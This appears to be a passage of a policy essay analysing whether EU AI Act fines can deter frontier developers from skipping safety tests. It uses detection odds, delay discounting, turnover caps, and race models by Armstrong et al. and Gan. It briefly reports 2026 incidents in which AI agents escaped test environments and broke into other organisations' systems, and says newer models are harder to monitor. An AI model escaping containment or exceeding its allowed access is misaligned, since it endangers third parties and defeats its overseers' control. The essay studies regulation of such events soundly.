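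dpa-AFX's *KI-Angriffe* (2026) first reported those requests on 9 October. On the same day the European Commission held a special meeting of its independent scientific panel about models that escape control. On 6 November the AI Office sent both companies more questions. DN's *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic* reports that Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, wanted to know how many incidents there had been, which had occurred in Europe, which models were involved and what the companies had changed since. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, adds that the Commission asked about reports that the newest models are technically harder to monitor.

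The replies arrived on 24 November, according to KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic*. In early December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported, citing unnamed sources, that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January. A Commission spokesperson confirmed only that it had sent requests and was assessing the replies. Four months after gaining its powers, the Commission had exchanged at most three rounds of correspondence about the year's best-known AI incidents and had opened no formal case.

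How likely and how quick a penalty is depends partly on staffing. Soares reports in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (2026) that the AI Office has 145 staff, including 38 working on AI safety and 34 on regulation and compliance. The Commission has proposed 38 more staff, subject to the EU's 2027 budget. Eight think tanks want 160 people working on enforcement by 2030, according to AI Founders' *EU AI Act má 36 úředníků* (2026).

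There are fewer than a dozen frontier developers, which makes up for some of this. If the 38 safety specialists did nothing else, there would be three or four for each developer. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a non-profit, told Soares that the Office should concentrate on the few providers with the most capable models. Unlike HSE, which could never watch every British workplace all the time, the AI Office could plausibly watch every frontier developer permanently.

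### What outsiders can see

Continuous monitoring depends on good information, and most of it comes from the developers. An open letter to EU leaders in November, which Uuk summarises, pointed out that the Act's most demanding duties rest on providers' own declarations. It called for the EU to be able to check claims about the computing power used in training and the results of evaluations. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk once the computation used to train it passes a threshold, and the developer does the counting. Evaluation results need checking because testers can report that they found no dangerous capabilities whether their search was thorough or careless.

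Internal use is even harder to detect. A developer can use a new model in its own research for months before release, with no customers to complain about it or outside researchers to test it. The Act gives companies that build on a model the right to complain to the AI Office about its provider, but no outside company builds on a model that is only used internally.

Providers of models with systemic risk must also report serious incidents. The Act defines these by their results: death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. Read literally, this definition leaves out a skipped evaluation, a disabled monitoring tool, and an agent that escapes but does little damage. Virkkunen describes the duty more broadly. According to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a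 questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026), she told Portuguese journalists that the companies must always report an incident. She said they had sent reports, but that the Commission had still learned of some cases from the press.

She also said that the companies sometimes don't know what their agents are doing. The summer's events support her. According to OpenAI, Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI concluded only on 20 July that its agents were probably responsible. Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack* reports that Anthropic found its three cases by reviewing more than 140,000 evaluation runs. If each case was a single run, an official who read 1,000 of those runs at random would have had about a 2% chance of finding any of the three.

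Insiders are the more promising source of information. The people who worked on a test know whether it was run properly, and the AI Office now has a whistleblower tool, a complaint tool and a reporting channel for companies that build on models. A single message from an engineer could raise $p_{\text{notice}}$ from near zero to near one, but that depends on the engineer believing that the Office would act and could keep the report confidential.

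### Whether the Act covers testing

For conduct the Act does not cover, $p$ is zero however large the fine. The Act generally exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, though not testing in real-world conditions. Many lawyers therefore think it does not cover the summer's incidents, which all happened during tests.

The Commission has two arguments for applying the rules to incidents during testing. An official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* accepted that the rules don't apply during testing itself, but argued that they start to apply if a model gets out and affects the EU market, as in the Hugging Face case. This would explain why the Commission keeps asking which incidents affected Europe. Bloomberg's sources suggested instead that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during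 internal research. Article 55 gives this some support, because it requires providers to assess and reduce systemic risks from developing a model as well as from selling it. The developers can reply that this duty applies only to models on the market, and that the general exemption would otherwise have no effect. Either side could win, so the first fine for conduct during testing would very likely end up in court.

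Until a court rules on it, the exemption for internal use gives developers some reason to keep models in-house. One of the Act's recitals, the explanatory passages before its articles, would free a provider from the model duties when it uses its own model purely for internal processes that aren't essential to a product for others and don't affect people's rights. But the same recital says that models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant duties, so it doesn't protect a frontier developer's strongest model. Developers have more room to avoid the duties through timing. A developer could launch a model in America first and bring it to Europe later, or keep selling a model from before August 2025, which need not comply until August 2027. Neither would be a breach, so the regulator would have nothing to punish even if it knew every detail.

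### Evidence and fault

Once the AI Office suspects a breach, it can demand documents and evaluate the model, and the Commission can order changes or restrict the model's sale. Mondaq mentions inspections of premises and interviews only for AI systems that the Office supervises, such as a developer's own chatbot. For the underlying model, the Office would apparently have to rely on documents and its own tests. Testing a model today can show that it is dangerous, but not whether the developer ran a particular check a year ago.

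The fine for a false answer is capped at 3%, the same as for the breach it hides, but a British case suggests that such fines can be tiny in practice. Society for Computers & Law's *This week's Tech-law round-up* reports that Ofcom, the communications regulator, fined Meta £450,000 for inaccurate answers to five questions in a review of business text messaging. That is about 0.0003% of the group's annual revenue. Ofcom sent the first notice in July 2024 and needed three further requests to sort out the answers, so penalising even a small, admitted breach took roughly two years.

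The summer's incidents also show how much fault can vary. OpenAI's agents got out through a previously unknown software flaw. Anthropic's testing partner, Irregular, misconfigured the test environment and left it connected to the internet, and the models then got into other organisations' systems through weak passwords and unprotected services. Leaving a connection open sounds more negligent than failing to foresee an unknown flaw. But Anthropic could blame Irregular, and the Commission could argue that OpenAI should have expected unknown flaws, since it was testing how well its models exploit weaknesses.

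The general-purpose AI code of practice, a voluntary set of commitments for showing compliance with the Act, makes fault easier to prove because the Commission can compare what signatories did with what they promised. Signatories include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Soares notes that X signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta did not sign at all. Companies that refuse to sign still have the same legal duties, but the Commission has no agreed standard to judge them by.

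### Resolve in Brussels and pressure from Washington

Even with enough evidence and proof of fault, the Commission can choose not to fine. Before August, researchers and civil-society organisations, including SaferAI, wrote to the Commission's president and to Virkkunen, urging them to use the new powers "with confidence and resolve". They argued that the whole regime's credibility depends on penalties in appropriate cases. Touzet expected the first three to six months, a period ending in early February 2027, to set the tone for years. The Commission has good reason to act early, because developers will base their estimate of $p$ on the first few cases, and if they settle on a low one, it would take many more cases to change their minds.

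Fining American AI developers, however, risks retaliation. After the Commission announced its €890 million fine on Google in July, Donald Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and warned that it would pay "a very big price". He has made American dominance in AI a central policy, and proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic would target two of the country's leading AI companies. A Commission official told Soares that the AI Office wants a "constructive dialogue" with providers. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) reports that Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament from the same party as the Commission's president, has complained that enforcement is not at the level he would like.

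Pressure from Washington will probably affect the size and timing of a fine more than whether the Commission opens a case. The Commission did fine Google, but the fines came to just over 1% of the maximum. Its officials hope that Trump's losses in the November midterm elections have weakened him. Virkkunen has also pointed out that several American states are investigating the incidents, which makes it harder to present a European case as an attack on American business.

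### Delay as a discount

The incidents happened in July 2026, and the Commission may open proceedings about six months later. Its first case under the Digital Services Act, against X, took two years from opening to fine. At that speed, a fine on OpenAI or Anthropic would come around the start of 2029, two and a half years after the incidents. Appeals would add more time. Google lost its last appeal in the Android case eight years after the fine.

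The table shows what a 3% fine with a one-in-five chance is worth at the time of the breach, as a share of turnover.

| Wait before payment | Developer earning 15% a year on its money | Developer earning 30% |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.60% | 0.60% |
| 3 years | 0.39% | 0.27% |
| 5 years | 0.30% | 0.16% |
| 8 years | 0.20% | 0.07% |

The longest delays should matter less for AI Act fines than for the unpaid Irish ones. Under the EU's financial rules, a company that appeals against a Commission fine normally has to pay it provisionally or provide a financial guarantee, in which case interest accrues. If the company pays provisionally, only the time taken by the investigation reduces the fine's present value. If it provides a guarantee, interest of, say, 4% a year recovers part of what a developer gains by keeping money that earns it 15%.

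If the cap is based on turnover in the year before the decision, a developer whose sales double every year could pay more for a late fine than a prompt one, even after discounting for the delay.

The more serious problem with delay is that developers replace their leading models within months. By 2029, a model released in 2026 without its evaluation would be obsolete, and any lead it gave would have turned into customers, investment and better successors. The managers who decided to skip the evaluation, whom the fine was supposed to influence, may have left.

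### Dividing the fine by its probability

The textbook remedy for a low $p$ is a larger fine $F$, equal to the gain divided by $p \times d$, as in the chemical firm's case. With $p$ at 0.2 and $d$ at 0.66, the fine must be about 7.6 times the gain. If a developer with a turnover of €5 billion gains €100 million by releasing a model without the required tests, the fine has to be around €760 million, or 15% of turnover, but the legal maximum is €150 million.

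Better detection doesn't solve this. If the developer were certain to pay the full €150 million three years later, the fine would be worth €98.6 million to it today, slightly less than the gain. With that delay, a 3% cap can't deter a breach worth more than about 2% of a year's turnover, even if the regulator catches every breach. The cap blocks the multiplier when the gain is large, which is when a developer is most tempted to commit a breach.

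Even where the law leaves room for a multiplier, English courts and European data protection authorities add the gain only once. One reason is that a fine of seven times the gain makes one company pay for breaches that other companies got away with, which is hard to reconcile with a fine proportionate to its own conduct. Another is that the authority would have to estimate $p$, and nobody knows how many breaches go unnoticed.

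### Larger fines and disclosure

A larger fine can also discourage a developer from reporting its own breach. On the invented figures above, a developer that keeps quiet has a 20% chance of paying a fine. If it reports itself, it removes the first two obstacles, notice and evidence, and the chance rises by 22 percentage points to 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.85, or about 42%. With a fine of €15 million, that increase costs the developer about €3 million on average, which the benefit of a reputation for honesty could easily outweigh. With a fine of €150 million, it costs about €32 million.

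Developers disclosed several incidents in 2026, but there is little evidence that they would do so under threat of large fines. OpenAI made its first disclosure after the victim had already gone public. Anthropic's disclosure is more impressive because the company searched for its own failures and published them. Both came before 2 August, when the Commission gained the power to issue fines, and both concerned tests that the Act may not cover. According to Reuters, Anthropic reported a fourth break-in in September, so the new powers have not stopped it from disclosing, but the expected fine has so far been close to zero.

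The bigger danger may be that companies stop checking their records for incidents. A developer that never reviews its 140,000 test runs can truthfully tell the AI Office that it knows of no incident. If the first large fine under the Act fell on a company that had searched its records and reported what it found, others could reasonably conclude that a thorough search was a mistake.

The law can avoid this by setting a lower fine for reported breaches. In the example, cutting the fine by a little more than half makes confessing no worse than staying silent, because a 42% chance of a €72 million fine and a 20% chance of a €150 million fine both carry an expected loss of about €30 million. A developer deciding whether to break the rule still expects to lose that amount, so the discount doesn't weaken deterrence. Removing the fine entirely for reported breaches would weaken it, since companies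 could then break the rule and confess without penalty.

Article 101 of the AI Act doesn't mention self-reporting, whereas the GDPR requires regulators to consider how they learned of a breach. Before it issues its first fine under the Act, the Commission could publish guidelines promising a fixed discount on fines for developers that report their own breaches, as it does for companies that confess to cartels. It would also need to penalize developers that don't look for breaches, or not looking would still be their cheapest option.

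## Turnover compared with what a developer gains

A frontier developer that skips a safety test hopes to reach customers and investors before its rivals. Last year's turnover can be a proxy for the gain from arriving first only if the two tend to rise and fall together.

### The economists' objection

Competition authorities have long fined firms according to their sales, and economists have criticised the practice. Bageri, Katsoulacos and Spagnolo (2013), in *The Distortive Effects of Antitrust Fines Based on Revenue*, compare it with the theory that began with Becker. A cartel's illegal profit and the harm to its customers are closely related, so in theory a fine could start from either. Most authorities start instead from the firm's sales in the cartel's market, and the EU caps the fine at 10% of the firm's worldwide turnover.

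Suppose two firms each earn €50 million from the same cartel, and fines are capped at 10% of turnover. One firm sells only the cartel's product and has a turnover of €500 million, so its fine can't exceed €50 million. The other also makes ships and televisions and has a turnover of €20 billion, so its fine could reach €2 billion. Bageri and colleagues see no reason why the second firm should face a higher maximum for the same offence. They add that this matters only when the fine would otherwise exceed the cap, which has been rare in European cases so far. Under the data protection authorities' method, though, the starting amount is a share of the cap, so sales in unrelated businesses raise the fine even when it is well below the maximum.

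Differences in profit margin cause a similar problem. Among firms that the Commission had punished for cartels, total revenue ranged from 5.8 times profit at Nippon Electric Glass to 117.4 times at Panasonic. A fine of 3% of turnover would take about 17% of a year's profit from Nippon Electric Glass and about three and a half years' profit from Panasonic. Bageri and colleagues conclude that firms with the same illegal profit could face fines that differ by a factor of 20. That figure is more an illustration than an estimate, because it comes from a handful of firms and uses their overall profit, not their profit from the cartel. But fines based on turnover clearly take a larger share of profit from firms with low margins, and Bageri and colleagues point out that industries with high research costs fare worst.

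A fine on revenue can also change how a firm behaves after it has decided to break the law. If it has a chance $p$ of losing a share $\varphi$ of its revenue, it expects to keep only $1 - p\varphi$ of each euro it takes. In the simplest version of the model, it reacts as though its costs had risen and charges

$$P = \frac{P_0}{1 - p\varphi}$$

where $P_0$ is the price it would charge without a fine. With a one-in-five chance of a fine of 30% of revenue, the price goes up by 6.4%. A fine on profit would leave the price alone.

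For an AI developer, the equivalent reaction would be to keep a risky model for its own research, where it adds nothing to turnover. The incentive to do this is weak under the AI Act's 3% cap, because a one-in-five chance of the maximum fine has an expected cost of only 0.6% of sales. If legislators raised the cap to 30% to deter more breaches, the expected cost would be 6% of sales, and some developers might well sell less of their AI and use more of it in-house.

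### Turnover is easier to check

Turnover is usually defended as a basis for fines because a regulator can read it from the accounts without working out the offender's gain. Bageri and colleagues accept that simple rules can save enforcement costs, but say that courts regularly estimate illegal profits when they award damages to a cartel's customers. American courts have to work out the gain anyway, because the maximum fine for a cartel is the highest of $100 million, twice the gain and twice the loss to victims.

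The gain from a violation is harder to estimate for an AI developer than for a cartel. An economist can compare a cartel's prices with prices before it formed or after it collapsed. A developer launches a model once, while rivals are releasing their own models and cutting prices the same month. Nobody can observe how the launch would have gone four weeks later, so experts for the two sides could easily produce estimates that differ by a factor of ten.

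Profit would be a poor alternative to turnover because it can be measured in several ways. Anthropic published its accounts in October 2026, before it listed its shares. For the first half of the year, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO filing shows revenue surge*, it had a net loss of $80.7 billion, an operating loss of $693 million and an "adjusted" operating profit of $1.6 billion. Most of the net loss was an accounting charge of $72.4 billion, which arose because notes that convert into shares became more valuable as the company's valuation rose. Lawyers could argue for months over which of these figures was the company's profit, whereas its revenue was a single figure, $16.3 billion.

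Turnover depends on some accounting choices. Anthropic counts sales through cloud partners in its revenue, while OpenAI counts only its own share of some such sales, according to the Russian news report *OpenAI заработала рекордные $10 млрд за квартал* (2026). If a customer pays a cloud company $100 to use a model and the cloud company keeps $20, the sale adds $100 to turnover under the first method and $80 under the second. The cap on a fine can therefore be 25% higher under the first method for the same business. But a developer that wants investors' money has little reason to make its sales look small, and once it has listed its shares, understating them could be fraud.

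Run rate, a recent month's revenue multiplied by twelve, is much less reliable than turnover for a completed financial year. Dina (2026) reported in *OpenAI valuation could reach $1.4tn in a $30bn bridge round* that OpenAI's annual revenue was nearing $70 billion. In November, reports of an investor meeting put its run rate at the end of September at about $50 billion. A 3% cap would be $600 million higher on the first figure than on the second. Lawmakers had good reason to use a completed year, even though its figures are out of date.

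### The cap for OpenAI and Anthropic

The next table applies the 3% cap to both companies, in dollars, assuming that the Commission decides on the fine in 2026 and uses 2025 turnover. OpenAI's yearly figures come from TechSpot's *OpenAI made $13 billion in 2025 and lost $21 billion doing it* (2026), and Anthropic's from its published accounts. The third-quarter revenues come from PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026). Both valuations date from November 2026. OpenAI's is from a funding round, as reported in *OpenAI gets $11 billion funding at $1.25 trillion valuation, source says* (2026), and Anthropic's is from its first day of trading, as reported in Moran's *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street* (2026).

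| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Turnover booked in 2024 | $3.7 billion | $386 million |
| Turnover booked in 2025 | $13.07 billion | $4.585 billion |
| Revenue in the third quarter of 2026 | $10 billion | $17 billion |
| Third quarter multiplied by four | $40 billion | $68 billion |
| 3% cap on 2025 turnover | $392 million | $138 million |
| Cap in third-quarter sales | 3.6 days | 18 hours |
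| Valuation | $1.25 trillion | about $2 trillion |
| Cap as a share of valuation | 0.03% | 0.007% |

OpenAI's cap is a little under three days' sales at its run rate of $50 billion. Anthropic now sells more than OpenAI, but its cap is about a third the size because it sold less in 2025.

The last row helps to show how much a developer would have to gain from a breach for it to be profitable. A company's valuation is investors' estimate of all its future profits. If skipping a test raised OpenAI's valuation by more than 0.03%, the breach would be profitable even if the company were certain to receive the maximum fine immediately. If the chance of the fine were one in five, and it came three years later while the company earned 15% a year in the meantime, the break-even gain would fall to about $52 million, or 0.004% of the valuation.

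This doesn't prove that skipping a test would raise OpenAI's value by even that much. Most of its valuation doesn't depend on any single test, and valuations move for many reasons. *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 per share* (Oreskovic, 2026) reports that Anthropic sold its shares at $83, which valued it at $1.5 trillion. The shares opened the next day at $111.50, raising the company's value by about $500 billion, more than 3,000 times its cap. Because market value can swing that much, it would be a poor legal basis for a fine, and a court could hardly isolate the effect of one breach on it.

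The gains developers expect don't depend much on current sales either. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the commentator Mowshowitz (2026) reads the company's core plan as "closing the loop", or using AI to improve AI, and notes Anthropic's claim that it will lose to rivals if it fails to do this. A model that speeds up the developer's own research may earn nothing from customers in its first months. Its value would appear in the turnover of later years, if at all, and the value of a month's lead depends on the race between developers.

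### Last year's sales in a fast-growing firm

Growth widens the gap between the cap and current business. If sales grow steadily by a factor $G$ each year and the Commission decides in the middle of a year, the previous calendar year's turnover is a share

$$s = \frac{1 - 1/G}{\sqrt{G}\,\ln G}$$

of the firm's current annual rate of sales. For a firm that isn't growing, $s$ is 1.

| Yearly growth in sales | Last year's turnover as a share of the current rate | 3% cap in days of current sales |
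|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 11 |
| Doubling | 51% | 5.6 |
| Tripling | 35% | 3.8 |
| Twelvefold | 11% | 1.2 |

OpenAI's turnover grew about three and a half times in 2025, and Anthropic's almost twelve times. A fine of 3% of the previous year's turnover would therefore equal about 3% of current sales for an established manufacturer with steady sales, but only about a tenth of that share for Anthropic.

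When turnover grows this fast, the date of the decision greatly affects the maximum fine. Moran reports that Anthropic had revenue of $33.2 billion in the first nine months of 2026. If the last quarter only matches the third, the year's turnover will be about $50 billion. A fine decided in December 2026 could then be at most $138 million, while one decided in January 2027 could be up to $1.5 billion. A fast-growing developer that expects a fine should therefore prefer an early decision, contrary to the usual advice to delay.

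A slow case can even make the fine large compared with the firm's size at the time of the breach. Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2025 was $1.16 billion, so a $1.5 billion fine in 2027 for a breach in those months would exceed its revenue for the period. But if the breach contributed to the firm's growth since then, the firm has also gained more from it.

### Loss-makers and conglomerates

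The same fines look heavier when measured against profit or cash. According to the Chinese news report *OpenAI财务数据* (杨, 2026), OpenAI spent $19.2 billion on research and development in 2025, more than its whole revenue. It made an operating loss of $20.9 billion and ended the year with roughly $25 billion in cash. It had no profit to pay a fine from, which is the extreme case of what Bageri and colleagues describe for research-heavy industries. Investors would have to cover any fine, along with the company's other losses.

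OpenAI could pay $392 million without much trouble. That is about 1.6% of the cash it held at the end of 2025, and Hindustan Times' *OpenAI completes $11 billion portion of funding at $1.25 trillion value* reports that the company raised $122 billion in March 2026. A fine would be harder to pay for a smaller developer that investors have stopped funding. If it had a turnover of $1 billion, lost another $1 billion a year and had $300 million left, its cash would last less than four months, and a 3% fine would take a tenth of it. For a start-up with a turnover of €50 million, the maximum fine is the fixed €15 million, or 30% of a year's sales.

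A fine that is painful to pay doesn't necessarily deter. The developer with four months' cash may be the one most tempted to skip the tests, because an early launch could bring in the next round of funding and save the company. Survival would be worth far more to it than avoiding a $30 million fine.

Alphabet, Google's parent company, had a turnover of about €355 billion (roughly $400 billion) in 2025, most of it from advertising. If the Commission can count the whole group's sales, the 3% cap for a breach by Alphabet's AI developers is about $12 billion, roughly 30 times OpenAI's cap and almost 90 times Anthropic's.

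Suppose all three companies skip the same test and each gains $1 billion from it. With the one-in-five chance and three-year delay used above, the expected penalty at the maximum fine is about $1.6 billion for Alphabet, $52 million for OpenAI and $18 million for Anthropic. Only Alphabet would lose by skipping the test, and that assumes the Commission imposes the maximum. At 42% of the maximum, the share Google paid in the Android case, Alphabet's expected penalty would fall to about $670 million, and it would gain too.

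There is an argument for fining a conglomerate on its total turnover. Alphabet can use a better model in its search engine, advertising, cloud services and phones, so a lead in AI may be worth more to it than to a company that only sells a chatbot. The same may hold for other groups, though nobody knows whether the extra value is anywhere near 30 times as large. Bageri and colleagues also note that firms could avoid expanding into other markets to limit their fines, but they doubt this happens often. To limit its fines this way, an AI group would have to spin off its laboratory and give up real control of it, all to protect against a fine it would probably never pay in full.

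### Other ways to set the amount

American states have mostly chosen fixed sums. California's S.B. 53 lets the attorney general seek up to $1 million per violation when a large developer fails to publish a required document, makes a false statement about its risks, doesn't report a serious incident or breaks its own safety framework. At its third-quarter rate, OpenAI takes in $1 million about every 13 minutes. New York's RAISE Act allows up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, down from $10 million and $30 million in the version the legislature first passed.

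Because California's fine applies per violation, a prosecutor might count every missing test separately, but it would take 392 violations to match OpenAI's maximum fine under the AI Act. The Californian law also punishes a skipped test only if the developer's own framework promised that test, which gives a cautious company a reason to promise less. Illinois' S.B. 315 requires outside evaluation, which may deter developers more than any change in the size of a fine could, since an outside evaluator can testify that a test never took place.

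California's S.B. 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024, would have based penalties on the cost of the computing power used to train the model instead of on turnover. The maximum would have been 10% of that cost, rising to 30% for later violations. The cost would have been calculated from average market prices for cloud computing at the time of training, so a company could not have lowered its maximum penalty by training on its own cheaper chips. The penalties would have applied only if the violation caused death, injury, or theft of or damage to property, or created an imminent threat to public safety, so a missing test alone would not have been enough.

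Training cost has an advantage over turnover because it gives some indication of what a developer expects to gain. A company that spends $1.5 billion training a model presumably expects it to be worth more than that. Training cost also accounts for models that the company never sells. A laboratory with no products has no turnover, so the AI Act caps its fine at €15 million, however powerful its model. Under the Californian formula, it would have paid as much as a rival with the same model and millions of customers.

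Deciding which computing counts would be difficult. Anthropic spent $8.9 billion on computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, but that includes serving customers as well as training. A court would need internal records to assign a share to one model, and the parties would argue over whether to include failed runs, early experiments and the cost of an older model whose outputs helped train the new one. Training a given level of capability also becomes cheaper over time, so the fine for an equally dangerous model would shrink. Politics may be a bigger obstacle. CSIS found that the most demanding state bills have failed, while those closer to what the industry already does have become law.

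Daily fines only enforce orders, so they can't punish a breach that is already over. Taking away the gain from a breach, as English judges should when they can quantify it, would best fit the purpose of deterrence.

### One breach under each rule

Suppose, using invented figures, that a developer with a turnover of $20 billion last year releases a model without the tests it promised in its safety framework. Training the model took computing power worth $1.5 billion. Skipping the tests saved $20 million and launching a month early brought in $980 million of extra profit, a total gain of $1 billion. It is the developer's first breach, nobody is hurt, and the developer takes 60 days to obey an order to hand over its test records.

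The amounts in the table are the most each rule would allow if it applied to this breach. Under California's vetoed bill, prosecutors would also have to show an imminent threat to public safety.

| Basis | Legal status | Amount | Follows the gain? | What the authority must prove beyond the breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed sum, S.B. 53 | In force in California since January 2026 | $1 million per violation | No | Nothing about money |
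| Fixed sum, RAISE Act | In force in New York from 1 January 2027 | $1 million, or $3 million if repeated | No | Nothing about money |
| Training cost, S.B. 1047 | Vetoed in 2024 | $150 million, or $450 million if repeated | Loosely | Market cost of the computing power |
| 3% of turnover, AI Act | In force in the EU since August 2026 | $600 million | Loosely | Last year's turnover |
| Daily penalty, 5% of daily turnover | In force in the EU for AI systems, doubtful for models | $2.7 million a day, $164 million in total | No, follows delay | The order and the refusal |
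| Saved testing costs only | English safety sentencing, on top of the fine from the tables | $20 million | Only in part | The price of the tests |
| Whole gain | English safety sentencing, where a court can quantify it | $1 billion | Yes | Profit with and without the breach |
| Twice the gain | American law on cartels | $2 billion | Yes | Profit with and without the breach |

The AI Act's cap of $600 million is the most an authority could fine the developer here without proving what the breach was worth. That is $400 million less than the developer's gain, and a fine at a tenth of the cap would be $60 million. An English court could in principle take the whole $1 billion, but it would probably recover only the $20 million that anyone can prove.

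A fine of twice the gain is also too small to deter the breach. With the same one-in-five chance and three-year delay, a $2 billion fine amounts to an expected cost of about $264 million for a developer considering the breach. The fine does at least rise with the gain. If the month's lead were worth $10 billion instead of $1 billion, the fine would be $20 billion, while the 3% cap would still be $600 million.

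Legislators could base the maximum fine on both turnover and gain. American cartel law already allows the highest of several amounts, and a similar clause in the AI Act could set the cap at 3% of turnover or twice the gain, whichever is higher. The Commission would have to prove the gain only when it wanted to fine more than 3%. This would raise the cap for the most profitable breaches, but those cases would take longer because a developer facing a fine of billions would contest the assumptions behind the estimate.

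Some of the evidence might come from the developer itself. Deterrence depends on the gain that managers expected when they skipped the test, and a company planning a launch usually forecasts what it would earn from each possible date. If it had forecast in its own documents that launching a month early would be worth $980 million, a court wouldn't need to estimate how the market would have developed without the breach. The AI Office could request those forecasts along with the test records. Developers would soon learn to be careful about what they wrote down, but it is hard to run a launch costing billions without a written forecast of earnings.

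## Whether fines can slow a race between developers

A developer's gain from launching a month early depends on how close its rivals are to launching. If nobody else is close, it gains a month's sales and little more. If two rivals are about to launch, the month may decide which company attracts customers, engineers and investors. To deter a developer from skipping a precaution, a fine has to offset that advantage as well as the money saved.

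### Competition and the gain from cutting corners

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; published as a journal article in 2016) gave an early formal model of several teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability between 0 and $\mu$, and chooses a level of safety $s$ between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus safety wins. The winner's AI works with probability $s$ and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at $1-e$, where $e$ measures how much it minds losing.

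Suppose no team knows how capable anyone is, itself included. If a team cuts its safety slightly, its chance of winning rises by the size of the cut divided by $\mu$, and each extra win is worth $s \times e$ to it. But among $n$ teams it had a one-in-$n$ chance of winning anyway, and that win is now less safe. Teams stop cutting when the two effects balance, at

$$s = \frac{\mu}{e\,n}$$

or at complete safety if this comes to more than 1. With three teams, $\mu = 1.5$ and $e = 1$, every team chooses $s = 0.5$, and half of all races end in disaster. With six teams the figure is 75%. If three teams minded losing only half as much, they would take every precaution.

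The model contains no fines, but it is easy to add one. Let $f$ be the expected penalty for a team that takes no precautions, with proportionally less for a team that takes some. Teams then choose

$$s = \frac{\mu}{e}\left(\frac{1}{n} + f\right)$$

With three teams, an $f$ of one third of the prize restores complete safety, and a team that skipped a tenth of the precautions would expect to pay only a thirtieth of the prize. With six teams, $f$ has to be half the prize. The penalty can therefore be much smaller than the prize, but it has to grow with the prize and with the number of competitors, and a fine set as a percentage of last year's sales doesn't grow with either.

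### Gan's race between three developers

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models such a race numerically. The model covers a "takeoff period", which starts when AI can automate machine learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each developer divides its computing power between customers, capability research and safety research. Computing power doubles every six months. Better models also speed up research, so by the end of the period the same computing power produces progress ten times as fast as at the start.

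Safety research builds up knowledge that makes every later model less dangerous. A capable model adds risk for every month it is in use, and training a stronger one adds risk at each step. Slowing down therefore exposes people to today's models for longer, but researchers will know more about controlling stronger models by the time they arrive.

A catastrophe at any of the three developers destroys the value of all three. If there is no catastrophe, each keeps a basic value and one of them wins a commercial prize. Arriving earlier raises a developer's chance of winning the prize. A developer that arrives one year ahead of two tied rivals has a 55% chance, compared with 33% if all three arrive together.

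A racing developer accepts another month of delay only if the month cuts the total hazard, meaning the monthly risks added together, by at least

$$N r + \kappa (N-1)\pi$$

Here $N$ is the number of developers, $r$ the monthly discount rate (0.25%), $\kappa$ the sensitivity of the prize to speed (0.075 a month) and $\pi$ the prize's share of the industry's value (one half). A developer loses 0.25% of its value by waiting a month, but it bears only a third of the hazard that its speed adds, so the first term is three times as high, at 0.75%. The second term, 7.5%, is the advantage that waiting would give its rivals. The total hurdle is about 8.3%. For the three developers as a group the hurdle is only 0.25%, because a delay that applies to everyone leaves each developer's odds of winning the prize unchanged.

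| Case | Computing power used for capability research | Takeoff period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three developers racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Three developers, prize unrelated to speed | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Common rule with at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| Two developers racing | 11% | 27.7 months | 53% |

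Gan stresses that these numbers describe a scenario and are not estimates. The 18 months, the 75% and the number of companies are inputs from a worked example in *How to pace the US frontier*, a 2026 blog post by the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress. The post gives the figures "for the sake of example". Gan also assumed that racing developers put half their computing power into capability research, then set $\kappa$ so that they would choose to do so. The prize's large role in the race therefore follows mostly from these assumptions.

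The direction of the result is more robust than its size. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25% instead of 75%, a common rule still cuts that chance to 3.8%, though the racing hurdle drops from 8.3% to 1.7%. But if the takeoff period is shorter than about 13 months, no value of $\kappa$ makes the assumed race stable, and the calculation no longer works.

Gan does not model fines, but the same equations can be used to calculate the penalty needed to keep developers to the common rule. When all three developers keep to the slow pace, one that secretly speeds up gains about 2.7% of its expected value for each month it saves. Better odds of winning the prize add 2.5%, earlier income adds 0.25%, and the developer's share of the added hazard subtracts 0.08%. For a developer worth $1 trillion, the expected penalty would have to be about $27 billion for each month gained. The AI Act's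 cap on fines for OpenAI or Anthropic, based on 2025 turnover, is below $400 million in total.

### One developer's restraint and the White House accord

A developer that slows down alone reduces risk much less than a rule that binds everyone. In Gan's scenario, if one of the three developers adopts the slow pace, the other two cut their research share only from 50% to 35%. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%, which is 27% of the reduction that a rule binding all three would bring. With a smaller prize, rivals might respond to modest restraint by speeding up.

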